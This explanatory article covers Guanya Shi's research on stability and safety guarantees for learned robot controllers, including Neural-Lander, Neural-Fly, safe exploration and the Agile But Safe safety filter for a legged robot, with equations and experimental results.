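# Guanya Shi on guaranteeing safety when learned models control robots

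## Why does Shi think learned controllers need guarantees?

Guanya Shi is a roboticist who combines machine learning with control theory, the mathematics of keeping a machine such as an aircraft or a walking robot on course despite outside disturbances. He studied mechanical engineering at Tsinghua University, defended his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in July 2022, and then was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Washington. According to his home page, *Guanya Shi 石冠亚*, he joined Carnegie Mellon University in September 2023. He leads the Learning and Control for Agile Robotics (LeCAR) Lab there and is also an Amazon Scholar, an academic who works for the company alongside a university post. Since his doctoral work, he has held that learning systems need formal guarantees against catastrophic failure before they are widely used in safety-critical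 machines. His faculty page still lists algorithms with such guarantees as one of his three research goals.

Shi's own statements are in his doctoral thesis, his talk abstracts and slides, and his lab's web pages. He has also co-written many papers, but the framing of a paper with eight authors can't be attributed to him alone. His home page links to a blog and recorded talks, but he appears to have given no published interview about safety. The CMU Robotics Institute's news item *New Framework From CMU, NVIDIA Enables Stiff Humanoids To Move With Agility* quotes him on household chores, delivery and industrial inspection as uses for humanoid robots.

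### The vocabulary, with cruise control as the example

A *policy* is the rule that turns what a machine senses into what it does. In a car's cruise control, it turns a speed reading into a throttle setting. The *dynamics* are the equations for how the car's speed changes with throttle, slope and wind. *Feedback* means that the policy keeps measuring the result of its actions and correcting for it. When the car slows on a hill, the gap between its actual and chosen speed grows, and the policy opens the throttle.

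An engineer can write such a policy by hand. In *reinforcement learning*, a computer finds one by trial and error, adjusting a neural network to raise a numerical score, for instance one that drops whenever the speed strays. The trials usually take place in a simulator, a program that computes the dynamics, because a simulated car can leave the road thousands of times without harming anyone. In *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, lecture slides for a Stanford course, Shi (2026) lists "safe" among the advantages of simulated data for this training, along with speed, low cost and no wear on the robot.

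A *stability guarantee* is a proof that, under stated assumptions, the error shrinks to within a known bound and stays there. Suppose that slope and wind can change the car's speed by at most c = 0.5 metres per second every second, and that the controller corrects at a rate b = 0.25, so that an error of 1 metre per second produces a correction of 0.25 metres per second every second. Write a(t) for the size of the error at time t. It grows at a rate of at most −b·a(t) + c, and a standard lemma then gives

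a(t) ≤ a(0)·e^(−bt) + (c/b)·(1 − e^(−bt)).

The first term decays exponentially and the second levels off at c/b, here 2 metres per second. Whatever its starting speed, the car ends up within about 2 metres per second of the chosen speed, provided no hill is steeper than the engineer assumed. This lemma recurs in Shi's thesis, *Reliable Learning and Control in Dynamic Environments* (2023), where the disturbance includes a neural network's prediction errors. Shi calls exponential stability "critical for learning-based control" for that reason. If the network is somewhat wrong, the final error is somewhat larger but does not grow without limit.

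A *Lipschitz bound* limits how much a function's output can change for a given change in its input. The Lipschitz constant of a function g is the smallest number L for which ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′. If the throttle policy has a small L, a flicker in the speedometer reading barely moves the throttle, but a trained network can have a very large L, so the same flicker might swing the throttle from idle to full.

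*Safety* also has a narrow meaning here. Shi defines a set of acceptable states and requires the robot's position and velocity to stay inside it. For example, a robot may have to stay clear of obstacles, or a drone may have to land at less than 1 metre per second. Stability alone does not ensure this, since a car can hit the one in front before settling at the right speed. Shi is concerned with crashes and loss of physical control. He appears to have published no view on wider risks from AI, such as misuse or systems that escape human oversight.

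### From Go to aircraft

The introduction to Shi's thesis opens with successes of machine learning. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the human champion at Go in 2016, and its AlphaStar reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft in 2019. In the same year OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, and in 2022 a Sony system outraced the best human players of the driving game Gran Turismo. Shi admires these results but notes that in all these settings data are easy to collect and mistakes do little harm. A bizarre move in Go can at worst lose a game, and for the robot hand "dropping the cube is not a big deal."

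Aircraft, medical robots and spacecraft are different because onboard computing power is limited, data are expensive to collect, and an error can kill. Shi reports that an aerospace director visiting Caltech wanted to use deep learning in designing, manufacturing and operating aircraft, but told him, "I need some guarantees." Shi thinks the director was right to ask, because the industry has spent more than sixty years making flight as safe as it is. To show how high that safety standard is, he cites figures on US deaths by mode of transport from a talk by Richard Murray, a control theorist at Caltech.

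| Means of transport | Deaths per billion miles |
|---|---|
| Human-driven car | 7 |
| Buses and trains | 0.1–0.4 |
| Airplane | 0.07 |
| Self-driving car | ? |

On these numbers, flying from Los Angeles to San Francisco is a hundred times safer than driving. Shi uses the question mark to show that the risk of learned systems was still uncertain. When he wrote, self-driving cars had covered far less than a billion miles, too little for a reliable estimate, although several people had already died in crashes.

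The problem is clearer with some arithmetic that Shi leaves out. At the human rate, one death occurs on average every 143 million miles, compared with one every 14 billion at the airplane rate. A company would need tens of billions of miles to show by driving alone that its cars were as safe as airliners, and each substantial change to the software would arguably restart the count. A proof about the controller's behavior is attractive because it does not require waiting for accidents.

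Shi then asks the thesis's central question: how can a system built on deep learning be about as safe as a human operator or a classical method while keeping the strengths of deep learning? He names three obstacles. Real environments are uncertain in complicated ways that change over time, so the learning has to be robust and adaptive. High-stakes tasks need control-theoretic guarantees, which calls for a single framework covering both learning and control. And engineers have to be able to build working machines from the theory.

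The second of these contains the step most open to dispute. The death rates show how safe a learned system would have to be, but not that mathematical guarantees are the way to get there. Airliners became that safe through decades of testing, redundant hardware, pilot training and accident investigation, as well as control theory, and human drivers, one of Shi's two benchmarks, have no proof of safety. A guarantee also holds only as long as its assumptions do. Shi does not argue for the step at length in the introduction. He makes his case mostly in the rest of the thesis, where he tries to show that guarantees are attainable for networks running on real robots and that the structure behind them also improves performance.

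### "Unreliable" is a weaker charge than "uncertifiable"

An *end-to-end* policy is a single learned network that maps sensor readings to actions without a hand-designed controller. Shi's best-known doubt about such policies is in the abstract of a 2021 talk, *Safety-Critical Learning and Control in Dynamic Environments*. He wrote that end-to-end deep learning methods are "often unreliable" in complex real-world settings, such as agile robots in hazardous or poorly sensed surroundings, and gave autonomous driving as an example. A year later, in his thesis introduction, he more bluntly called deep-learning-based methods "not ready to be deployed" where the stakes are high.

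Both remarks describe the methods of the time. Neither rules out ever certifying an end-to-end policy, as a passage in the thesis makes fairly clear. Shi compares model-based learning, in which the engineer first learns the dynamics and then designs a controller around them, with model-free learning, which trains the policy directly. He says that rigorous guarantees of safety and robustness are "much easier" to obtain with the model-based approach, and that it often needs less data and is easier to interpret. He also grants that model-free learning is potentially more flexible and may come closer to the best possible policy overall, and he recommends combining the two.

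(The phrase "end-to-end" has a second use in the thesis that can mislead. An "end-to-end guarantee" there is a proof covering the whole chain from the amount of training data to the robot's final error. Shi wants more of those.)

The chapter on Neural-Lander, a drone-landing system that Shi built with seven co-authors, gives three reasons why neural networks are hard to trust inside a control loop. Networks need a lot of data, and flight data are slow to collect. Their output can be unpredictable, which matters more in a loop than elsewhere because a controller's mistake moves the robot and so changes the controller's next input. Shi reports that networks without a suitable Lipschitz bound could make drones crash. Finally, networks are hard to analyse, so a designer struggles to prove that the loop is stable.

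The loop also violates an assumption of classical learning theory, that training and test data are independent draws from one distribution. If a drone has practised only slow landings and then attempts a fast one, the physics is the same, but the drone passes through combinations of height and speed that its training data hardly cover. Shi describes this mismatch, known as domain shift, as the key challenge for safe exploration, because the model's accuracy on old flights no longer indicates its accuracy on the next one.

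Relying on cameras adds to the problem. Shi and colleagues trained three neural networks to detect the position and orientation of objects, each on simulated images randomised in a different way, and tested them on two real photographs containing an object labelled as milk. The three detections disagreed widely in one photograph but almost coincided in the other, although only the lighting had changed, and by an amount a person would scarcely notice. Shi concludes that such detectors are very sensitive to their training data and can be overconfident, so a robot that relies on a single one may act on a wrong position without any warning. The two photographs are a good example of the kind of failure he has in mind, but they do not measure how common it is.

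For linear systems whose equations do not change over time, engineers can design a good estimator and a good controller separately and then combine them, a result called the separation principle. Shi points out that the principle fails in general for nonlinear or time-varying systems, which include most robots, and that a good estimator joined to a good controller can in the worst case be unstable. Even for a linear system, the mathematically optimal combination of the two can tolerate almost no error in the model of the machine, as the control theorist John Doyle showed with an example in 1978.

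Overconfident vision and the failure of the separation principle affect modular, model-based robots just as much as end-to-end ones, which counts against reading Shi simply as a critic of end-to-end learning. The proofs in his thesis assume that the robot's position and velocity can be observed directly. In most of his experiments, this required a room fitted with motion-capture cameras. He lists guarantees for robots that rely only on their own sensors as future work.

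### Putting control structure into reinforcement learning

Shi proposes building knowledge of the machine into the learning algorithm. On its research page, the LeCAR Lab observes that most reinforcement learning algorithms, such as the widely used TRPO and SAC, are general-purpose and can be applied to almost any task. Control engineers instead design very different methods for different machines, and those methods succeed because they exploit each machine's structure. The lab wants to encode that structure in black-box reinforcement learning to make it "more data-efficient, robust, interpretable, and safe." Nearly the same sentences appear in the closing chapter of the thesis, so the programme goes back at least to 2022. In an October 2024 seminar abstract, Shi still wrote that combining learning with control can enhance safety.

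A conventional drone controller is an example of "structure". It has two layers. The outer layer computes, perhaps 50 times a second, how much thrust and tilt the drone needs to follow its path, and the inner layer produces that tilt, perhaps 400 times a second. Taken separately, each layer has a mathematical form for which stability proofs exist. A general-purpose learning algorithm starts without this structure and has to learn something equivalent from data. Learning even part of it can take a lot of data. Shi estimates that learning the full dynamics of a landing drone would take an hour of flight data, compared with five minutes if the network learns only what the known physics leaves out.

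The lab says it is particularly interested in "hierarchical and superpositional" approaches. "Hierarchical" presumably means layers like those of the drone, with learning in one or more of them. The lab does not define "superpositional", but the thesis describes a scheme that fits the name: a hand-designed controller supplies a basic command u, and a learned policy adds a correction Δu. Neither arrangement provides a guarantee by itself. If nothing limits the size of Δu, the learned part can completely override the designed part, so a proof needs some further restriction on the network.

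Structure can also limit what a controller can do. Shi notes that the two-layer drone controller assumes the inner layer can keep up with any tilt the outer layer commands, so it may be unsuitable for acrobatics such as flips. A single controller that computes the motor commands directly avoids this assumption, but its stability is much harder to prove. An engineer who wants both proofs and agility has to find a structure that allows agile flight and can still be proven stable. Shi's main evidence that this is possible comes from Neural-Lander and Neural-Fly, two drone systems with neural networks in the control loop.

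## How can control theory make a learned component safe?

Neural-Lander and Neural-Fly follow the same recipe. The engineer writes down the known physics, trains a network to predict only the force that this physics leaves out, and hands the prediction to a controller with a stability proof. In his thesis, Shi describes a robot's motion with the equation

M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q) = Bu + f(q, q̇, u, t).

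Here q is the robot's position, q̇ its velocity and q̈ its acceleration. M(q) is the inertia matrix, which is just the mass when q is a drone's position. C(q, q̇)q̇ represents the Coriolis forces, g(q) is gravity, u is the control command, and B is the matrix that turns commands into forces. The last term, f, is the residual dynamics, which includes every force missing from the rest of the equation. It may depend on the position, the velocity, the command and the time t. For a drone, it comes mostly from the air.

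The controller computes its command from

Bu = M(q)q̈_r + C(q, q̇)q̇_r + g(q) − Ks − f̂,

where f̂ is the network's prediction of f. Write q_d for the path the robot should follow and q̃ = q − q_d for its position error. The quantity s = dq̃/dt + Λq̃ combines the velocity error with the position error, weighted by a gain Λ, and if s becomes small, so does q̃. The reference velocity q̇_r is the path's own velocity plus a correction back towards the path. The terms with M, C and g supply the force that the known physics requires, −Ks is feedback with gain K, and −f̂ cancels the predicted air force. Putting this command into the equation of motion leaves

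M·ds/dt + Cs + Ks = f − f̂.

The network's error is then the only thing pushing the robot off its path.

The stability proof tracks a single number, V = ½sᵀMs, which behaves like the energy of the error. V is a Lyapunov function, which El Mabsout (2022), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, describes as a function that is positive everywhere except at the target and that the controller can always keep from rising. Here feedback reduces V in proportion to the square of s, while the network's error can increase V only in proportion to s. Far from the path, the feedback has the larger effect and V falls. Close to the path, the two effects can balance, so the robot ends up within a fixed distance of it. The lemma from the cruise-control example gives the exact bound. El Mabsout says stability is often a safety criterion in its own right. On a Segway with an unstable controller, for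 example, the tilt would grow until the rider fell.

### Neural-Lander

The air beneath a drone's rotors produces extra lift close to the ground. Engineers' formulas for this ground effect assume steady airflow, but the air under a landing drone is unsteady. Soon-Jo Chung, one of Shi's two doctoral advisers, told the magazine Tech Briefs that a drone landing with a conventional controller stops about 10 centimetres up, hovers, and then drops.

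In *Neural Lander*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict the missing force. (The second Shi is Xichen Shi, a fellow student. Caltech named both Shis and Michael O'Connell as co-lead authors when the team presented the work in May 2019.) An expert pilot flew a 1.47-kilogram drone by hand for 350 seconds, which the thesis rounds to five minutes. The flight covered heights from 5 centimetres to 1.5 metres and ended with random movements in all directions. For each moment, the team multiplied the drone's mass by its acceleration, then subtracted gravity and the expected rotor thrust. The remainder was the force from the air, which the network learned to predict from the drone's height, velocity, orientation and motor commands.

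The team used *spectral normalization* to keep the network's output from jumping. The network alternates between multiplying its input by a matrix of weights and setting negative numbers to zero. Setting negatives to zero never increases the distance between two inputs, and multiplying by a matrix increases it by at most a factor called the matrix's spectral norm. The Lipschitz constant of the whole network therefore cannot exceed the product of its matrices' spectral norms. The designer chooses a limit, L, for that product. After every training step, the algorithm in Shi's thesis scales down any of the N matrices whose norm exceeds L^(1/N), so the product never exceeds L. Neural-Lander's network has five matrices, so a limit of 32 would allow each of them a norm of 2.

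The true Lipschitz constant is usually smaller than this product, because the matrices rarely all stretch in the same direction, so the method restrains the network more than necessary. Computing the exact constant is intractable in general, and Shi accepts the loose bound because his networks are small, with fewer than 100,000 parameters.

The Lipschitz limit also resolves a circular dependence. The ground effect depends on how fast the rotors spin, so the predicted force f̂ depends on the command u, but the controller needs f̂ to compute u. Neural-Lander puts the previous command into the network, computes a new command from the prediction, and uses that one in the next round. Each round multiplies the difference between two candidate commands by at most ‖B†‖·L, where B† is the matrix that converts forces back into commands. When ‖B†‖·L is below 1, the differences shrink and the commands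 converge on a single solution. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds would reduce any initial difference to less than a thousandth of its size. Without a limit on L, the differences could grow with each round.

This argument assumes the drone's state stays fixed while the rounds proceed. In flight, the controller makes only one substitution per update, and the drone moves between updates. The proof therefore also assumes that the command changes between updates by at most ρ‖s‖ for some small number ρ. Shi and colleagues give an approximate argument for this assumption, which is that the motors and the tilt controller respond so much faster than the position controller that the other quantities barely change within one update. In the thesis, Shi also works out the case where the change stays below a fixed constant instead, which adds that constant multiplied by L to the learning error.

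Under these assumptions the position error shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than

ε / (λ(Λ) · (λ(K) − Lρ)),

where ε is the network's largest error anywhere in the region where the drone flies, and λ(Λ) and λ(K) are the smallest eigenvalues of the gain matrices, meaning the gain in the weakest direction. The theorem also requires λ(K) to be larger than Lρ.

In an example with invented numbers, the network is wrong by at most 0.3 newtons, λ(K) is 6 newtons per metre per second, Lρ is 1 in the same units, and λ(Λ) is 2 per second. The drone then settles within 0.3 / (2 × (6 − 1)) = 0.03 metres of its path. Without the network, L is zero and ε is the entire air force. If that force reaches 1.2 newtons, the bound is 1.2 / (2 × 6) = 0.1 metres, more than three times as large.

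Doubling the feedback gain to 12 would cut the 3 centimetres to about 1.4, but stronger feedback also amplifies sensor noise and makes the command change more between updates, which raises ρ. L involves a trade-off too. If a larger L raised Lρ to 6 in the original example, the denominator would be zero and there would be no guarantee. If the designer makes L very small, however, the network may be too smooth to follow an air force that changes sharply, and ε grows.

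The flight tests compared Neural-Lander with the same kind of controller without a network. Each drone had to rise to 1 metre and land, and the results are averages over ten flights. With the conventional controller, the drone ended 13 centimetres above the ground, while Neural-Lander brought it all the way down. Sideways drift fell by 90 per cent along one horizontal axis and by about a third along the other. In a separate comparison, replacing the network with a linear formula left the drone 7 centimetres above the ground, so the gain depended on the network's ability to represent a curved relationship.

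In a harder test, the drone flew around an ellipse that passed partly over a table, so the ground effect began and ended abruptly at the table's edge. The average height error fell from 15.3 to 2.7 centimetres. The team had collected new data around the table and added the drone's horizontal position to the network's inputs, so the network had learned where that particular table stood, and its predictions near the edge would presumably have been wrong if the table had been moved.

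Shi and colleagues had crashes when they flew Neural-Lander without spectral normalization. Shi blames the lack of a suitable Lipschitz bound, which he says can let small noise destroy stability. These crashes are the most direct evidence that the mathematical condition matters in practice, although the team did not report how many flights crashed or how large L was in those networks. They also compared predictions from networks with and without normalization for descents faster than any in the training data, and only the normalized network's predictions remained smooth.

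### Neural-Fly

Neural-Lander's network stays fixed once training ends, so it cannot respond to a change in the wind. For that the drone needs *adaptive control*, in which the controller keeps revising its estimate of an unknown force during flight. Revising an entire network fifty times a second is too slow for a drone's onboard computer, and the changing network could produce unpredictable output. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, therefore split the unknown force into two factors:

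f(q, q̇, w) ≈ φ(q, q̇)·a(w).

The network φ describes how the aerodynamic force depends on the drone's motion, and it is the same in every wind w. The vector a contains a few coefficients, twelve in the paper's experiments, that describe the current wind. Training fixes φ in advance, and the controller adjusts only the vector a during flight.

The team trained φ on twelve minutes of flight data, two minutes in each of six constant winds from still air to 6.1 metres per second. The training algorithm repeatedly picks one wind and takes two separate batches of data from it. It finds the coefficients a that best fit the first batch, then adjusts φ so that the same coefficients also fit the second. This prepares φ for flight, when the drone has to determine a from a small amount of recent data.

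A drone leans into the wind, so a network could recognise the wind from the drone's tilt and memorise a separate answer for each of the six cases, which would be useless in a seventh. To counter this, the team trained a second network to identify the wind from φ's output. The training penalises φ whenever the second network succeeds, which moves information about the wind out of φ and into a.

During flight, the controller updates its estimate â by the rule

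dâ/dt = −λâ − Pφᵀ R⁻¹(φâ − y) + Pφᵀ s.

Here y is the drone's latest, noisy measurement of the air force. The term with φâ − y corrects â when the predicted force disagrees with the measured one. The term with s corrects â when the drone is off its path, even if the force prediction looks good. R reflects how noisy the measurements are, and P sets the size of the corrections, which are larger for coefficients that are still uncertain. An estimator that used only the force measurements could destabilise the drone when combined with the controller. Including the term with s allows the team to prove that the two are stable together.

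The remaining term, −λâ, pulls the coefficients gently towards zero. It solves an old problem in adaptive control. Many earlier methods guarantee exponential convergence only if the robot's path keeps revealing information about every coefficient. A hovering drone, for instance, reveals little about coefficients that matter only in fast turns. With the pull towards zero, the proof no longer needs such a path. The theorem then bounds the final position error by the largest value over time of

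C₁‖d‖ + C₂‖ε‖ + C₃(λ‖a‖ + ‖da/dt‖),

where d is the part of the air force that no choice of coefficients can reproduce, ε is now the measurement noise, da/dt is how fast the wind changes, and C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants that depend on the network and the gains. The drone may thus stray further in gusts or with a poorly trained φ, but only in proportion. Because of λ‖a‖, the bound stays above zero even in a steady wind with a perfect network and perfect sensors. That is the price of doing without an informative path.

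The team tested Neural-Fly in front of a wall of 1,296 fans at Caltech. The drone flew a figure-eight 2.5 metres wide, completing one lap every 6.28 seconds, in winds up to 12.1 metres per second, about twice the strongest wind in training. The table gives the drone's average distance from the path in centimetres. INDI and L1 are leading methods that estimate the air force directly from recent measurements, without a learned model. "No learned features" means Neural-Fly's update rule with φ replaced by a constant.

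| Wind (m/s) | Conventional | L1 | INDI | No learned features | Neural-Fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 4.2 | 9.9 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| 8.5 | 14.7 | 11.1 | 8.2 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| 12.1 | 21.6 | 21.3 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 8.7 |
| 8.5 ± 2.4, varying | 28.2 | 11.6 | 10.3 | 12.1 | 6.9 |

O'Connell and colleagues report errors that are on average 66 per cent smaller than the conventional controller's, 42 per cent smaller than L1's and 35 per cent smaller than INDI's. They explain that a method that works only from recent measurements always lags slightly, whereas φ predicts how the force will change as the drone turns. The comparison with the version without learned features supports this explanation, since the two differ only in φ.

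However, the advantage over INDI is 54 per cent in still air but only 14 per cent in the strongest wind. In the thesis introduction, Shi describes the result more generously, as an average error "down to 3cm" in gusty winds of up to 12 metres per second and an improvement of "one order of magnitude" over the baselines. The 3-centimetre error was measured in still air, and the largest improvement in the table is about fourfold.

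Other tests suggest that the method can transfer between drones and work outdoors. With a φ trained on a different drone, about half as heavy, the errors were only slightly larger and still below those of INDI and L1 in every wind tested. Outdoors, using satellite positioning instead of motion-capture cameras, the drone strayed from its path by an average of 7.5 centimetres in wind of up to 4.9 metres per second. In lighter winds, the drone, which is 85 centimetres across, also flew through gates 110 centimetres wide.

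### Learning without a pilot's data

Both systems need someone to collect training data safely beforehand. In a chapter on safe exploration, Shi asks how a drone could learn a fast landing by itself without crashing while it learns. The drone starts with a very slow landing, which is safe even with a poor model of the ground effect. From the data, the algorithm learns a better model and bounds that model's error along each faster candidate landing. It surrounds each candidate path with a tube whose width is proportional to the error bound plus the noise, then picks the most aggressive landing whose whole tube stays within the safe limits. The drone flies that landing, and the cycle repeats with the new data.

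It is hard to bound the error in states the drone has not yet visited. One of Shi's bounds multiplies the usual statistical error by the largest ratio between how often the new path visits a state and how often the old flights did. If a fast landing spends 10 per cent of its time in conditions that made up 1 per cent of the earlier data, the bound becomes at least ten times as large. It also limits only the average error, whereas the tube must contain the worst error. A second bound covers the worst case near the old data, but it requires knowing how sharply the true aerodynamic force can vary.

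In simulations of a pendulum and a landing drone, the algorithm moved from cautious to aggressive paths while remaining safe, and it achieved faster landings than the standard statistical method Shi compared it with. He reports no physical flights with it. The algorithm must start with at least one provably safe path, and Shi notes that without one the problem has no sensible formulation.

### What the proofs take for granted

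In the last chapter of the first part of his thesis, Shi sets out the limits of these guarantees. The most important is that the theorems assume a known bound on the learning error. For Neural-Lander, this bound is on the network's worst error anywhere in the region of flight. For Neural-Fly, the assumption is that φ can adapt well enough to any new wind. The proofs derive a bound on the robot's error from a bound on the network's error, but they assume the bound on the network's error rather than prove it. The theorem did not rule out a large d in winds of 12.1 metres per second, which were far beyond the training data. The flights in those winds showed that d was small enough.

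Shi wants more end-to-end guarantees, which would not need this assumption. Classical learning theory can bound the learning error from the amount of data, but the bounds depend on a measure of how many different functions a model can represent. Modern networks have so many parameters that the bounds are, in his words, "more or less vacuous", meaning that they are true but too weak to rule out a crash. Limiting a network's spectral norms helps, and Shi relies on this in the exploration chapter. He considers the problem open for nonlinear robots in general.

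The proofs also assume that the robot is *fully actuated*, meaning that its motors can produce a force in every direction in which it can move. The controller needs this to cancel f in whatever direction it acts. A drone with four rotors meets this assumption only because the two-layer controller handles its tilting separately. For robots that cannot be divided up this way, Shi writes, the designer generally needs much more prior knowledge, such as a suitable Lyapunov function. Walking robots add contact forces to the equation, which is one reason the method does not apply directly to humanoids. Shi also lists motor limits as a problem that requires planning several steps ahead.

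Finally, the proof assumes that position and velocity can be observed directly. In the outdoor flights they could not be, so Neural-Fly used an estimate from satellite and motion sensors as if it were the true state. This worked, but the proof does not cover it. Cameras are harder still, and Shi warns that with partial observation a designer may have to give up some performance to make the robot robust against learning errors. The method also depends on a simple equation that makes most of the prediction and leaves a small remainder for the network, and no such equation exists for what a camera will see. Neural-Lander needed about 15,000 data points, Neural-Fly 36,000, and a related system for drones flying close together 1.4 million. Shi expected control from cameras to require even more.

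## Can a safety filter let a robot move fast without collisions?

Neural-Lander and Neural-Fly keep a drone close to a path that an engineer has already chosen. A four-legged robot running through a furnished hall has to find its own way between obstacles as they come into view, and the faster it runs, the less time and distance it has to correct a mistake. Suppose the robot can slow down by at most 3 metres per second every second. From 1 metre per second it stops within 17 centimetres, but from 3 metres per second it needs 1.5 metres, nine times as far.

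Most earlier controllers therefore kept legged robots below 1 metre per second among obstacles, according to *Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which Shi co-wrote. In simulation, the researchers trained a running policy with three different rewards for speed and found that it became safer only when it ran slower. As its average speed rose from 2.04 to 2.55 metres per second, the share of runs that ended in a collision rose from 15.5 to 26.1 per cent.

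### How a safety filter works

A safety filter is a layer between the policy and the motors. *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), divides the filter's work into monitoring, which checks the policy's proposed action, and intervention, which changes the action if it would lead to danger. The designer can then train the policy purely for its task and build the filter without knowing the task. An ideal filter changes an action only if the robot could no longer guarantee avoiding a collision after taking it, so the filter limits the policy's performance no more than safety requires.

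The filter has to distinguish safe states from unsafe ones, and a state can be unsafe before the robot hits anything. With the braking limit above, a robot running at 3 metres per second towards a wall 1.2 metres away can no longer stop in time. A *safe set* contains only states from which the robot can avoid failure at all future times. Engineers have two standard ways to define one.

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the largest possible safe set. Let g(x) be the distance to the nearest obstacle in state x, counted as negative if the robot overlaps it. The value of a state is

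V(x) = min{ g(x), max_u min_w V(x′) },

where x′ is the state one step later, u is the robot's command and w is a disturbance such as a slip. The formula assumes the best command at every step and the worst disturbance. V(x) is then the smallest clearance the robot will ever have. In the wall example, that is the present distance minus the braking distance, 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3 metres. The safe set consists of all states where V is zero or more. The filter passes the policy's action if V will stay there even under the worst disturbance, and otherwise substitutes the safest action.

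The usual method calculates V on a grid that covers every combination of values of the state variables, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six variables. A four-legged robot with twelve joints has 24 variables for joint positions and speeds, plus more for the motion of its body.

A *control barrier function* usually describes a smaller safe set but is much cheaper to use. It is a function h(x) that is zero or more inside the safe set, and for which the robot always has some command that satisfies

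dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x).

The condition allows h to fall quickly far from the edge of the set but does not allow it to fall at the edge. Of the commands that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal, so it slows the robot gradually, whereas a reachability filter may switch abruptly.

Suppose h is the distance to the wall and α is 2 per second. The robot may then approach at up to 2 metres per second when it is 1 metre away, and at up to 1 metre per second when it is half a metre away. Slowing down on this schedule requires a deceleration of α² times the distance, which is 4 metres per second squared at 1 metre. The robot can manage only 3, so distance alone is not a valid barrier function for it at this α. Hsu and colleagues consider finding valid barrier functions for complex robots an open research problem.

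A filter can also prevent collisions by being so cautious that the robot becomes useless, for example by never letting it move. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that could not find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead.

### Agile But Safe

Shi and his colleagues used a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kilograms. It has far too many state variables for the grid method, so they trained a network only to predict whether one particular running policy would reach its goal without a collision. The system has four networks, all trained in simulation.

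One network converts images from a depth camera into eleven distances along rays that fan out over 90 degrees in front of the robot. The *agile policy* turns these distances, the position of the goal and readings from the robot's body into target angles for the twelve joints. Its training rewarded running fast and reaching the goal in time, and deducted 100 points for a collision. Shi and his colleagues call this policy end-to-end, the kind whose reliability he had doubted in 2021. They acknowledge that it does not guarantee safety by itself.

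The third network estimates the *reach-avoid value*. Let ζ(s) be positive if the robot is colliding in state s, and let l(s) be zero or less if it is within half a metre of the goal. The value is

V(s) = max{ ζ(s), min{ l(s), V(s′) } },

where s′ is the next state when the agile policy is in control. The inner part is zero or less if the robot has arrived or will arrive safely later, and the outer part makes the value positive if it is colliding now. Low values are therefore good here, the reverse of the convention in the previous formula. Because the next action always comes from the agile policy, training does not have to search for the best possible action. It needs only recordings of the policy at work, and the team collected 200,000 simulated runs.

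Collisions happen suddenly, so a smooth network has difficulty predicting them. The team therefore relabelled the ten time steps up to each collision so that ζ rose in stages from −0.8 to 1. Without this relabelling, the network missed collisions at the sides of obstacles, and the complete system's collision rate was 14.7 per cent instead of 5.7 per cent.

The agile policy stays in control while the estimated value is below −0.05. The threshold is slightly below zero to allow for errors in the estimate. At −0.05 or above, a *recovery policy* takes over. This fourth network receives no information about obstacles and serves only to reach a commanded velocity as fast as possible. It may drop the robot's knees to the ground to brake.

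The system searches for that velocity, which consists of a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate. For each candidate, the value network computes what the reach-avoid value would be if the robot were already moving that way. Among the candidates with a value below −0.05, the search looks for the one that would bring the robot closest to its goal over the next 0.05 seconds. It starts from the current velocity and takes at most five steps of gradient descent, which is quick enough to run on the robot. In effect, it looks for a motion from which the agile policy could safely take over again. The weakness is that the search assumes the recovery policy will reach the chosen velocity fast enough, although a robot moving at 3 metres per second cannot slow to 1 instantly.

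For the main test, He and colleagues placed eight obstacles in a simulated area of 5.5 by 4 metres, which made it much more crowded than most of the training environments. They compared the system with the agile policy alone and with a Lagrangian policy, a single network whose training automatically adjusts the penalty for collisions. The speeds are averages over successful runs.

| System | Success (%) | Collision (%) | Out of time (%) | Speed (m/s) |
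|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agile But Safe | 79.1 | 5.7 | 15.2 | 2.08 |
| Agile policy alone | 77.3 | 21.7 | 1.0 | 2.39 |
| Lagrangian policy | 77.4 | 9.1 | 13.5 | 1.41 |
| Lagrangian policy with the filter | 70.5 | 2.8 | 26.7 | 1.22 |

The filter removed about three quarters of the agile policy's collisions and reduced its speed by 13 per cent. Without the filter, no setting of the speed reward did as well. The most cautious unfiltered version ran at about the same speed as the filtered system but collided in 15.5 per cent of runs. On these figures, He and colleagues are right that the filter breaks the trade-off they had measured between speed and safety.

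The success rate hardly changed, though. Collisions fell by 16 percentage points while timeouts rose by 14, so the filter mostly turned crashes into failures to arrive. That is a large improvement for a robot among people, but the speed column leaves out the runs in which the robot never arrived. He and colleagues explain that the robot can get stuck in a pocket of dense obstacles, and they suggest giving it a memory or a rough route. The exact switching point made little difference, as the collision rate stayed between 4.3 and 5.8 per cent with thresholds from −0.001 to −0.1.

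On the physical robot, the system succeeded in at least nine of ten runs in each of three places: a dim corridor, a furnished hall and a playground. Ten runs are too few to establish a low collision rate, because even ten without a collision would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate as high as 26 per cent.

On a slide from his talk *From Sim2Real 1.0 to 4.0*, Shi describes the system as "safe & robust" and gives its speed as up to 3.1 metres per second, which is the agile policy's peak speed. In the three obstacle runs for which He and colleagues report speeds, the robot peaked at 2.5 to 3.0 metres per second and averaged 1.5 to 2.3.

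The filter works only as well as the value network, which was trained only with obstacles that stood still. The robot did dodge people and a moving stroller, but He and colleagues warn that something moving faster than the recovery policy's top speed may still hit it. The network also receives no joint angles, so it gives the same value to a stumbling robot as to one running normally at the same velocity. It also can't react to an obstacle that the camera network misses, which caused the system's one collision in the corridor.

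### Safe Deep Policy Adaptation

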